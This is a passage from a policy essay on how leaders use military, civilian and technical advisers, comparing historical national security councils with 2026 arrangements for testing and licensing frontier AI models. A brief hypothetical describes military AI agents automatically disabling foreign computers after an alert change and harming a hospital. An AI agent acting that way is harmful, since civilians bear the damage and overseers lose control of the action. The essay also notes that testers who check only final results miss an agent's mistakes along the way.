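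Todd Sechser reached a different conclusion in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (2004). He compared countries rather than periods of American history, and found that states where civilians firmly controlled the armed forces were less likely to start military disputes than states where officers had more influence. Officers may be more aggressive when nobody can overrule them. But they also tend to gain power in countries with dangerous neighbours or weak governments, and statistical adjustments can only partly account for this.

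The three studies can be reconciled if officers who only advise are cautious about starting wars and officers who rule are not. Betts's results are more relevant to the United States and Britain, where civilians are firmly in charge. They give little support to the fear that having more generals as advisers would lead to more wars, or to the hope that generals would restrain a president once the fighting had started.

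### From the use of force to the release of a model

None of these scholars studied advice on whether to develop a technology. An officer who advises against a war may be thinking of the soldiers he would lose, a concern that doesn't apply when he asks for a more powerful AI model. His caution about fighting may even make him want the model more, as insurance. In 1950 the Joint Chiefs wanted the hydrogen bomb partly because they hoped it would deter a war.

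The atomic decisions are closer to the choices over AI, but there are only a few of them, and an important difference is who owns the technology. The American government owned the laboratories, the reactors and the bombs, so Truman's advisers could decide whether the country would build the weapon. Companies now build frontier models with their own money and sell them to civilians. In November 2025 Generous and colleagues complained that the government had little ability to use the most powerful models for much of its important defence work, because it lacked the computing facilities and bought too slowly. The Pentagon has since given many more people access to such models, but it still depends on their developers.

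AI executives who advise a president have a financial stake in the decision, unlike the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949. An executive may lose a fortune if the government halts training, or gain one if it halts only his rivals. Some executives have still called for a slower pace, just as some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb opposed using it.

The Los Alamos scientists who proposed an AI factory to find new threats argue, much as the Joint Chiefs did in 1950, that a country cannot safely leave a dangerous possibility for its rivals to explore first. These scientists are civilians, as are Hegseth and Stanley, who have pushed for speed in the Pentagon. A president who consulted only civilians could easily hear nothing but arguments for going faster.

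Trump would learn more by checking what each adviser's organisation would gain or lose. Differences between organisations could be larger than any between soldiers and civilians. This is hard to confirm because the Joint Chiefs' advice on frontier models, if he has asked for any, is not public.

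## Whether standing councils improve decisions or give the armed forces a veto

If advisers tend to recommend what suits their own organisations, a president needs those organisations to check one another. Some standing councils have provided that check and others have given the generals a veto, and the councils' rules explain much of the difference.

### Jost's study of crises since 1946

*Bureaucracies at War* (2024), by the political scientist Tyler Jost, is the most systematic attempt to find out whether the way leaders take advice affects their decisions. Jost calculated that states have fallen short of their goals in more than half of the international crises they have started since the Second World War. Some leaders misjudged such crises more often than others, and Jost examined whether the rules for handling advice from diplomats, military officers and intelligence agencies helped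 to explain the difference.

Jost looked at whether officials could easily get information to the leader, and whether they could see and challenge one another's information. In an integrated system they can do both. In a siloed system each agency reports to the leader without knowing what the others have reported, so mistakes go uncorrected. In a fragmented system the leader keeps officials at a distance, and they gradually lose the motive to collect information that nobody will use. Jost also identifies a rare "dictatorial" type but mostly sets it aside, according to *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Mastro's (2025) review of the book.

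A country can have a council and still be siloed. In the 1990s Pakistan's prime minister heard regularly from diplomats, officers and intelligence officials in the Defence Committee of the Cabinet, but those officials had few ways to share information at lower levels. In 1999 Nawaz Sharif approved an operation to seize the Kargil heights in Kashmir because he expected little diplomatic reaction, although, as Jost points out, Pakistan's diplomats knew other governments were unlikely to tolerate it.

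Jost classified the national security systems of 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. States with integrated systems were significantly less likely than those with siloed or fragmented ones to start a crisis and then fail to achieve their main aims. Mastro thought the most important statistical result was that the type of system predicted a country's performance in crises better than whether it was a democracy.

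Jost also compared the same country under different arrangements. His article *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* covers China's fear of a Nationalist invasion in 1962 and its border conflict with the Soviet Union in 1969. Mao Zedong consulted his officials widely in 1962, but by 1969 he distrusted them and had cut them off. He ordered an ambush of Soviet troops, believing this would make Moscow ease the tension, although some Chinese diplomats quietly doubted that the Soviet threat was so severe.

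India's experience illustrates the opposite risk to a military veto, which is that a leader gives defence advisers too little weight. India inherited a system modelled on Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, but Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister, changed it to keep control of the officials and protect his domestic programme. He then set up outposts on the disputed border with China, expecting no retaliation. His defence advisers feared that India could not hold them, but he relied on civilians. China attacked in 1962 and won.

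The statistics are weaker evidence than they appear because leaders choose their own systems. Jost argues that they choose an integrated one only when they do not feel threatened by well-informed officials, and a leader who feels that secure may also judge crises better for other reasons. In partial answer, Jost points out that nearly two in five leaders changed from one type of system to another, most of them years into their time in office, so the arrangements do not simply reflect a leader's personality. But the event that prompted the change may also have affected the leader's judgement.

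A prime minister also cannot infer from a statistically significant difference how many mistakes a new council would prevent. Mastro objected that officials often lack good information themselves, and that leaders may dismiss accurate intelligence because it conflicts with what they already believe. She found it unclear which kind of system gathers information fastest.

Jost's study covers decisions to start a confrontation with another state, and the advisers in it are mainly diplomats, military officers and intelligence officials. It has no data on scientists or on decisions to restrict a technology. His explanation of how advisers correct one another is therefore probably more useful for frontier AI than his statistics.

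### Germany's war plan

Before 1914 Germany had one of the best general staffs in the world but no council to connect the staff's plans with foreign policy. The army and navy answered to the Kaiser, Wilhelm II, and dozens of officers had the right to see him privately. The chancellor ran foreign policy. When Wilhelm discussed a possible European war with his military and naval leaders on 8 December 1912, he did not invite the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg.

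The German General Staff expected to fight France and Russia together. General Alfred von Schlieffen planned to send most of the army through neutral Belgium, defeat France quickly and then turn east. Britain had promised to protect Belgian neutrality, so the route risked war with Britain too. Senior diplomats had known about the route since about 1900 and had mostly accepted that it was the army's business. Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, later said that he had warned in 1913 that Britain might intervene, but the army kept the route.

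Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke, made the plan even less flexible. He dropped the alternative of sending most of the army against Russia and added a surprise attack on the Belgian fortress city of Liège, which had to begin within days of mobilisation. Other countries could mobilise and keep negotiating, but for Germany mobilisation now meant invading Belgium almost at once. Bethmann apparently learned about the attack on Liège only on 31 July 1914, when the crisis was nearly over.

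The next day Wilhelm wrongly thought Britain might keep France out of the war, and told Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that he could not improvise the movement of a million men. German troops entered Belgium on 4 August, and Britain, whose Cabinet had been divided over whether to fight, declared war that night.

The historian Gerhard Ritter, who published Schlieffen's papers in 1956, blamed this on soldiers who planned without political direction. A council might have changed less than his argument suggests, because the civilians had known about Belgium for years and deferred to the army. But it would have given Bethmann a regular chance to ask what mobilisation involved, and years to act on the answer.

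### Iraq and the unused committee

Britain's cabinet committee on defence and overseas policy did not meet while Tony Blair was preparing for war in Iraq. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported this in his 2004 review of the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. Between April 2002 and the invasion the following March, a few ministers, officials and military officers held about 25 informal meetings instead. The full Cabinet discussed Iraq 24 times in the year before the war, but it did not receive officials' papers, which Butler thought excellent. Ministers outside the small group therefore had little with which to check what Blair and his closest colleagues told them.

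Sir John Chilcot, a retired civil servant, led a much longer inquiry that reported in 2016. He found that Blair had sent George W. Bush a note in July 2002 promising to be with him "whatever", and that Blair had not agreed the note with his colleagues. Chilcot thought the note made it very difficult for Britain to withdraw its support later. In January 2003 ministers approved sending three brigades without a full account of the risks. Blair did not put any minister clearly in charge of planning for the aftermath, and Chilcot called that planning wholly inadequate.

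A committee would have had a better chance of noticing that nobody had worked out how Britain would run southern Iraq, because the departments that had to supply the people and money would have taken part. It would not have corrected the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons, since its members would have read the same reports.

David Cameron hoped that his National Security Council would prevent another Iraq. In 2011 it discussed intervention in Libya. General Sir David Richards, the Chief of the Defence Staff, had doubts, but Cameron went ahead, so attending the council did not give the general a veto. The council did not ensure good planning for the aftermath either, as the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee complained in 2016. The committee suggested that officials and officers who disagreed with the council should be able to ask the prime minister for a formal direction.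 This is sensible because it would record the objection and leave the prime minister in charge.

### Japan's liaison conferences

In 1941, Japan's leaders agreed at liaison conferences between the cabinet and the high command to go to war, though several of them doubted Japan could win. The conferences began in 1937, lapsed the next year and resumed in 1940. The regular members were the prime minister, the foreign minister, the army and navy ministers, and the chiefs of the army and navy general staffs.

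Several rules gave the soldiers the upper hand:

- The constitution of 1889 put the armed forces under the emperor's direct command. The chiefs of staff reported to him, so the prime minister could not give them orders or insist on seeing their plans.
- The army and navy ministers had to be serving generals or admirals. The government introduced this rule in 1900, relaxed it in 1913 and restored it in 1936. Either service could bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister and refusing to supply another, as the army did in July 1940.
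- At least four of the six regular members were therefore serving officers.
- Army and navy staff officers drafted most of the important papers and settled the wording between themselves before the civilians saw it.

The conferences had no clear legal power over the cabinet, but in practice ministers did not reopen what they had agreed there. The most important decisions went to a meeting with the emperor, who usually stayed silent.

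In early September 1941 a liaison conference accepted a military paper under which Japan would decide on war if the United States had not met Japan's demands by about early October. Prince Konoe, the prime minister, wanted to keep negotiating, but General Hideki Tojo, the army minister, refused the American demand to withdraw troops from China. Konoe resigned in October, and Tojo replaced him as prime minister while remaining army minister and a serving general.

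On 29 November 1941, Japan's foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, asked the conference when the war would start, since he could not conduct diplomacy without knowing. The navy's chief of staff lowered his voice and gave him the date, which was nine days away. Japan's aircraft carriers had already sailed for Hawaii. The exchange is in the army's notes, which Nobutaka Ike translated in *Japan's Decision for War* (1967).

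The officers also hid their doubts from one another. Navy leaders seriously doubted they could win a long war with the United States, but for years they had justified their budgets by the need to prepare for one. In October the navy minister would not tell the army plainly that the navy was not confident of winning, and left the decision to Konoe. The conferences brought the right people together, but a frank answer would have reduced the navy's funding and standing, and Konoe could not force its leaders to give one.

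### Turkey's National Security Council

Turkish officers overthrew the government in 1960, and the 1961 constitution created a National Security Council in which military leaders sat with ministers. Officers seized power again in 1980. Their 1982 constitution gave council seats to the Chief of the General Staff and the commanders of the army, navy, air force and gendarmerie. The civilian members were the prime minister and the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and the interior. The president chaired the council, and until 1989 he was Kenan Evren, the general who had led the 1980 coup.

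The constitution required the cabinet to give "priority consideration" to the council's decisions. A 1983 law reserved the post of secretary-general for a serving general or admiral. His staff could demand information from ministries and check whether they had carried out the council's decisions, so the armed forces had a permanent way to supervise civilian government.

In February 1997 the commanders used the council against Necmettin Erbakan, Turkey's first Islamist prime minister. After meeting for about nine hours, the council issued a list of measures against religious influence, including school changes that would close the lower grades of religious schools. Erbakan signed the list a few days later and resigned in June. But the council's rules were only part of the pressure on him. Tanks had driven through a town near Ankara earlier in February, and he knew the army had removed governments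 before.

Turkey changed the rules of its National Security Council while it was trying to join the European Union. Constitutional amendments in 2001 made the council's decisions advisory and gave civilians a majority by adding the justice minister and the deputy prime ministers. A 2003 law ended the secretariat's power to supervise ministries and opened its top post to civilians. In 2004 a diplomat, Yiğit Alpogan, became the first civilian to hold it.

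The army still had other ways to intervene. In 2007 the General Staff posted a warning on its website about the choice of the next president, but the government rejected it and won an early election. In 2016 some officers attempted a coup. The reforms made it much harder for commanders to present a threat as ordinary advice, but the army could still threaten a government.

### Eisenhower, Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs

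Dwight Eisenhower's National Security Council met almost every week, and he chaired about nine meetings in ten. A Planning Board of senior officials from the departments prepared its papers. When the officials could not agree, they set out the competing positions for Eisenhower to choose between. An Operations Coordinating Board followed up on the council's decisions. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs attended as an adviser, and a civilian assistant to the president, who spoke for no department, managed the process.

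Senator Henry Jackson led an investigation of the system and concluded that it produced too much paper and too many vague compromises. John F. Kennedy agreed. Within weeks of taking office in January 1961, he abolished the Operations Coordinating Board and stopped using the Planning Board, and he relied more on small meetings.

In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles, trained by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Cuban forces defeated them in three days. The Joint Chiefs had given an earlier plan, with a different landing site, a "fair" chance of success. Their written assessment gave no number, but the general who led it later said he had meant about 30%. President Kennedy wanted a quieter operation, so the CIA moved the landing. The Chiefs still preferred the original site, but their view apparently did not reach Kennedy clearly. The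 CIA kept the plan from most of its own analysts, who could have told Kennedy that a popular rising against Castro was unlikely.

General Maxwell Taylor investigated the Bay of Pigs failure for Kennedy. He found that senior officials had directed the operation through improvised meetings, without considering the plans in writing or recording their decisions. Eisenhower recalled asking Kennedy after the invasion whether he had made his advisers debate the plan in front of him or had seen them one at a time.

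Eisenhower's advisory system might not have stopped the Bay of Pigs landing. Fred Greenstein and Richard Immerman defended that system in *Effective National Security Advising* (2000), and the system's side-by-side papers would probably have shown Kennedy that the Chiefs preferred a different landing site. But the CIA had started the project under Eisenhower, who kept it in a small secret group outside that system. He never had to decide whether to launch it, so nobody can compare the two presidents' decisions directly. The psychologist Irving Janis offered another explanation in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), that Kennedy's advisers had kept their doubts to themselves to preserve the group's unity, which can happen in a formal council too.

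Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 is also evidence against always preferring formal systems. He again used an improvised group, but this time its members disagreed openly in front of him. The end of Eisenhower's system probably does more to explain why Kennedy missed the weaknesses of the Bay of Pigs plan than why he wanted a landing.

Lyndon Johnson moved even further from Eisenhower's model and made many decisions on Vietnam at informal Tuesday lunches. Mastro summarises Jost's view that Johnson, and to a lesser extent Kennedy, avoided the council partly for fear of officials' dissent. Jost notes that several war games had forecast that bombing would not stop North Vietnam from supporting the insurgency in the South, but Johnson escalated anyway in 1965.

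### The rules that separate good councils from bad ones

| Council | Chair | Balance of members | Force of its conclusions | Control of the staff work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1940–41 | Nobody with authority over both sides | At least four of six were serving officers | Binding in practice | Army and navy officers |
| Turkey, 1982–2001 | The president, who was a general until 1989 | Five officers, four ministers and the president | Cabinet had to give them priority | A serving general or admiral |
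| Turkey after the reforms | The president | Civilian majority | Advisory | Post open to civilians |
| United States under Eisenhower | The president | Civilian members, with the Chairman as adviser | Advisory | A civilian assistant to the president |

The balance between military and civilian members probably matters less than the power of the chair. A president who can overrule or dismiss generals could safely listen to five of them. Konoe had no such power as Japan's prime minister, so having fewer officers on the council would not have let him control them. The number of officers still has some effect, because a foreign minister outnumbered by them will find it hard to reject a paper they have already agreed on.

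Whether a standing council gives the armed forces a veto depends largely on whether its advice binds the government. Once Turkey's constitution required the cabinet to give priority to the National Security Council's decisions, a minister who ignored them seemed to be defying the constitution. When advice is not binding, commanders have to persuade the government. Control of the secretariat matters nearly as much, because whoever writes the first draft decides which options the council will discuss.

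Two more rules follow from the experience of Germany and Japan. Ministers need the right to see military plans, including what will happen automatically once they give an order. No department should be able to stop the government from working by withdrawing its member. Japan's rule on service ministers did more damage than the seating at the liaison conferences, because it gave the army a veto over who governed.

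### What this means for a council on frontier AI

The head of government should chair a council on frontier AI. If the defence minister chaired it, the health or finance minister would have to take objections to a rival department. One senior officer could represent the armed forces, with others attending when their work comes up. A scientist should have an equal right to speak. The council should advise, the head of government should decide, and the record should show who disagreed. A civilian could run the secretariat, with officers and scientists on loan.

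Ministers should also know which decisions the armed forces have already made for them. Suppose that, at a higher alert level, military AI agents would respond to a major cyber attack by disabling the foreign computers it seemed to come from. A prime minister might raise the alert level thinking it a precaution, much as Bethmann thought of mobilisation, and find that the agents had disabled a hospital's computers in another country. The council should read such plans in peacetime and ask how to stop each one after it has started.

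In Washington and London, a military veto over AI decisions is more likely to come from control of something the council cannot replace than from withholding a minister, since officers there have no power to bring down a government that way. If the NSA alone could run the classified test of a model's cyber skills, for example, its director could delay a decision by not finishing the test. Clearing another evaluator to repeat the test would weaken the director's power to do this.

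Britain's AI Cabinet Committee carries little risk of a military veto, since officers cannot be members. Burnham is more likely to repeat Nehru's mistake of deciding without hearing what the armed forces know. Officers have a narrow majority on the Pentagon's committee on advanced AI, but this should do little harm, since the committee cannot make binding decisions.

The White House is further from an integrated system. Writing in August 2025, before the Super Intelligence Force existed, Mastro thought Trump fitted Jost's description of a leader who fragments his institutions because he feels threatened by expert officials. The Force could make the system more or less integrated, depending on whether Clayton brings the departments' disagreements to Trump or settles them first.

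If Jost is right about leaders' fears, the problem is also hard to fix by law. Congress could require a council on AI to meet every month, but a president who expected its members to use what they learned against him could hold the meetings and make his decisions elsewhere. A rule that sends written dissent privately to the president, and keeps a copy for later investigators, might therefore work better than one that lets members take their objections straight to the press. The president would have less reason to avoid the council, and the copy would still make it harder for him to claim afterwards that nobody had warned him.

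## Whose technical assessment the advisers rely on

A council with a good chair and a strong rule on dissent can still give bad advice if the test results it relies on are wrong. Ministers and generals can argue about what a result means for the country, but few could tell whether the testers ran the model properly. Most of those who could tell work for the company that built the model. Governments have therefore set up their own testers, and in 2026 American officials, companies and legislators disagreed about who those testers should be.

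### How a model becomes a covered frontier model

The executive order of June 2026 requires a classified cyber test, built by the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps defend civilian networks. Under the order, a developer that wants to take part can ask officials whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. The NSA Director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the White House science adviser, the director of CISA and others in the Department of War. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government up to 30 days of early access. The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together, so that organisations such as hospitals, banks and utilities can strengthen their defences early.

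The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still be taking part. The government gets the model for this period before trusted partners do, and the developer then chooses when to release it to the public. The order sets out no procedure for cases where testers find something alarming on the last day.

The order is ambiguous about what the NSA Director decides. One sentence directs the three agencies to "determine the threshold" and then assigns "such a determination" to the Director. Most commentators take this to mean that he decides whether each model qualifies. Read literally, it could also give him the final decision on where the threshold lies.

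Developers can refuse to hand over a model, but they may not be able to avoid the label, because the NSA could presumably test a model that is already on sale without asking the company. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that the agency decides by "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The NSA's deputy director said in August that it wanted access to all the models, but declined to name the companies that had joined the programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

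Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that outsiders could not answer questions such as which models it covers.

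The programme's one known gap is open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. The White House told developers in August that it would leave these models out. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) noted that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, promoted American open-source AI on the same day. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models because nobody can recall them after strangers have copied them, whereas a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers.

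### The NSA or a civilian tester

In May, before Trump signed the order, the Washington Post reported that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test AI models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model testing* (2026). The order mostly settled the dispute in the NSA's favour.

The NSA's supporters can point to its skills and its ability to keep secrets. Hickok (2026), who opposes the arrangement, accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. The Treasury and CISA were also in a weak position to lead. The Treasury was new to the subject. In late April the NSA and CAISI had access to Mythos, the Anthropic model that prompted the order, but CISA did not, according to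 Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). CISA had also lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, Horizon found. Although the three agencies formally share the job, the NSA probably has to do most of the technical work.

OpenAI and others in the industry wanted a civilian agency to evaluate the models, with a larger role for CAISI. CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, some on models the public has never seen, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. CAISI also has a mandate to test for biological dangers. The order's benchmark does not cover these, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would stay below the threshold.

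The other argument for a civilian tester is that more people can check its work. Hickok objected that the order gives the Government Accountability Office no role and does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* suggests a reasonable compromise in which the detailed tests stay secret but the government publishes a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

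OpenAI has its own reasons to prefer CAISI, since a company can more easily accept a small agency that relies on voluntary agreements than an intelligence service. The argument may still be right, but a president should know about OpenAI's interest when he hears it.

CAISI has also had unstable leadership and a small budget. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. These details come from an Associated Press report reprinted in HeadTopics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. The centre has stopped publishing its research. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), released by his office, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, raised reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing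 its test findings.

The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) cited two anonymous former officials who said that staff there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope this will bring the centre more money and attention, while critics fear that the White House will soften its findings to please the industry. The arrangement may leave the centre, though civilian, no more independent than the NSA.

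The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, run the classified tests as a check on the NSA. They would report whether a model exceeds the threshold or falls short of it, or that the result is uncertain. The NSA Director would still decide, but with another organisation's methods and results to consider. The memo puts the cost at $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. It argues that a second set of testers could catch cases where the government would hold up a harmless model for no benefit or let a dangerous one through.

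These centres take no money from AI companies, but their main sponsor would be the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA, so they would be more independent of OpenAI than of General Rudd. It would be better if CAISI repeated some of the tests as well. According to Horizon, its staff already work with the NSA's AI Security Center on evaluations, so the government would not have to start from nothing.

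Whoever does the testing should also keep a full record of what an AI agent did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies such tests, told the Associated Press that older methods looked only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way, which an adviser who sees only the pass rate would miss.

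### British access to American models

Britain's AISI is better funded than its American counterpart, but none of the leading AI companies are British. Britain benefited from this arrangement in April 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the NSA's British counterparts have said they had access to Mythos through AISI, so they relied on a civilian institute for the model. CISA, a US government agency, was still waiting for access.

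On 12 June the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and on Fable 5, a related model that the company had released for general use three days earlier. The reason was partly a technical dispute, which RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes as a disagreement over a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that officials thought adversaries might exploit. The controls were on foreign access, but Anthropic had to withdraw the models from the public altogether, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. This was probably because a company that sells over the internet cannot easily tell which users are foreign.

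Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It had planned to open the model to everyone that day. British organisations outside the group had to wait until at least 8 July, when the administration reportedly approved a broad launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term ...".

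British access to the American models has since resumed. But the British government had no formal say in either decision, and an export control applies to friendly governments as well as foreign banks unless the American government makes an exception. AISI therefore needs permission from both the company and the American government to test a model. If either refuses, the prime minister's advisers have to judge the newest model from what its developer publishes or from their experience of the previous one.

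Conner also found it unclear whether the American framework stops companies from sharing covered models with foreign governments. Even if sharing is allowed, AISI may count as one of the "other trusted partners" and receive a model up to 30 days after the NSA does. Britain could reduce the risk of late or no access by writing access for AISI into an agreement with Washington. In return, it could offer AISI's test results, since the shrinking American centre needs good results from elsewhere.

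The June events also change how much the covered label matters. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully create a compulsory licensing system without authority from Congress. The export controls show that he may not need one. Commerce already had powers over exports, and after it used them on Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to agree to a nominally voluntary request. The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing. That may be too strong a term for two cases in one month, but officials' technical judgement did affect who could buy a model, and outsiders could not check that judgement.

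### Company executives among the advisers

The White House has asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on the risks of AI, according to the Associated Press. The council includes David Sacks, its co-chair; Jensen Huang of Nvidia; Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies; Mark Zuckerberg of Meta; and Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google. The council may therefore comment on rules for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are rivals of Meta and Google.

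These people know a great deal, but their interests differ. A rule on open-weight models, for example, might hurt Meta and help a competitor. Few of them would gain from a general slowdown, though, so the report is likely to be weakest on whether to slow down. The White House could ask scientists with no stake in the companies to write the chapter on that question.

Companies also recruit former officials. In August 2025 Anthropic formed a national security advisory council with two former senators, a former acting defence secretary and former senior officials from the intelligence and nuclear agencies. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA Director, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Such people can explain a government's concerns to engineers. They can also call former colleagues in government, who may treat what they hear as a friend's advice rather than a company's.

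Technology executives also move into the military. In June 2025 the US Army made four of them part-time lieutenant colonels, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer at the time. The army appointed them to help it adopt new technology, and conflict-of-interest rules apply to them. But an AI council that classifies its members as military or civilian could now count an AI executive as military.

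Private evaluation firms do not fully avoid these problems. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, have both promoted them, but the companies can limit what the firms see and stop using them. A government should therefore treat the firms' findings as a useful addition to its own tests.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon were renegotiating the contract under which the armed forces used Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved.

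The Pentagon's officials said they had no plans to do either. They objected that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Congress and the courts already limit surveillance, and the department has its own rules on autonomous weapons. The officials also argued that a commander cannot stop during a war to ask a company how it interprets a contract.

Anthropic replied that it knew from building its models that they were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person. On surveillance, it argued that a promise to obey the law would offer less protection than it seemed to, because the law had not kept up. Agencies can legally buy records of where Americans go and what they read online, and an AI system could combine these scattered records into a profile of almost anyone.

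The talks collapsed in late February. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", which bars defence contractors from using its technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. OpenAI quickly signed its own contract for classified work. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation. Meanwhile, the NSA, which is part of Hegseth's department, was using Anthropic's Mythos.

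The Pentagon had the better argument about authority. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and planning would be very difficult if a dozen suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses. But Anthropic's argument about the technology was stronger, because it had tested Claude more than anyone else and was advising its customer against a use that might fail. It was also entitled to turn down a contract, and the department could have accepted that and bought from OpenAI. By also labelling Anthropic a security risk, the department gave other developers a reason not to disclose their models' weaknesses.

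The dispute also makes later technical judgements harder to trust. Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations, now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. Rudd, who decides which of Anthropic's models are covered, works for Hegseth. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the choice of trusted partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. There is no public evidence that this has happened. A published standard for trusted partners, which the Federation of American Scientists also proposed, would make such misuse easier to spot.

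### Tizard and Lindemann

Britain argued for years over technical advice before and during the Second World War. In January 1935 the Air Ministry set up a small committee under Henry Tizard, a chemist who ran Imperial College, to find out whether science could help stop bombers. The ministry had asked Robert Watson-Watt, a radio expert, about a "death ray". His assistant, Arnold Wilkins, calculated that such a weapon was not feasible but that radio waves reflected from an aircraft might reveal its position. On 26 February the two men detected a bomber several miles away near Daventry. Tizard's committee backed the idea, which became radar, and he later persuaded the air force to practise the methods for guiding fighters by radar before the equipment was ready.

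Winston Churchill, then out of office, got his friend Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist, onto the committee that summer. Lindemann supported radar but wanted more effort on other ideas, including detecting aircraft by their heat and dropping small mines on parachutes in front of bombers. He quarrelled with the others and took his complaints to Churchill. Patrick Blackett and A. V. Hill resigned from the committee in 1936, and the air minister re-formed it without Lindemann. Tizard was right about priorities, since radar was essential in the Battle of Britain and the parachute mines achieved very little.

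When Churchill became prime minister in May 1940, Lindemann became his closest scientific adviser. In June a young Air Ministry scientist, R. V. Jones, found signs that German bombers were navigating by radio beams. Lindemann was doubtful at first, but Jones's evidence persuaded him and he told Churchill. Tizard was sceptical at a meeting with Churchill on 21 June. An aircraft found the beams that night, and Tizard soon resigned from his advisory post. Lindemann was right this time, and Churchill heard the evidence quickly because the two were friends.

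Lindemann could be good at testing other people's claims. In 1941 he had a civil servant, David Butt, examine more than 600 photographs taken during British night raids. Only about a third of the aircraft whose crews reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it, which the air force had not wanted to believe.

Lindemann was less strict with his own figures. In March 1942 he told Churchill that the bombers Britain expected to build by the middle of 1943 could make about a third of the German population homeless. Tizard checked the calculation and concluded that the estimate was about five times too high. Blackett, working separately, thought it was six times too high. Lindemann answered that the effect would be catastrophic even if his figures were wrong, and the bombing went ahead. C. P. Snow, who admired Tizard, wrote in *Science and Government* (1961) that a survey after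 the war had found the estimate ten times too high. Historians have since criticised Snow for making Lindemann too much of a villain, and the air force had received its orders to bomb cities in February, before Lindemann wrote his paper. Tizard had not opposed bombing in principle, but he was right that the estimate was far too high.

Churchill's confidant Lindemann was right about the German navigation beams but wrong about how many houses bombing would destroy, and Churchill's trust in him was no guide to which advice was sound. Tizard and Blackett could have told Churchill that the bombing estimate was doubtful, because both had the data and could redo the calculation. A president who receives the NSA's assessment of an AI model has less protection against error if nobody outside the agency has run the same test. The president should ask for a second result from testers who have had the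 same access to the model, and see both results before deciding.

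## Whether advice can arrive in time

Running a second test, holding a meeting of departments and writing a dissent all take time. By the time an adviser finishes a careful paper on a model, the developer may have replaced that model. How much this matters depends on how fast models improve compared with how fast advisers work.

### How far models move while a report is in progress

One common measure of progress is the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. Rosen and Covino wrote in *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that estimated model performance is doubling every four months. They did not define performance, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026)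 and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) give about the same doubling time for task length.

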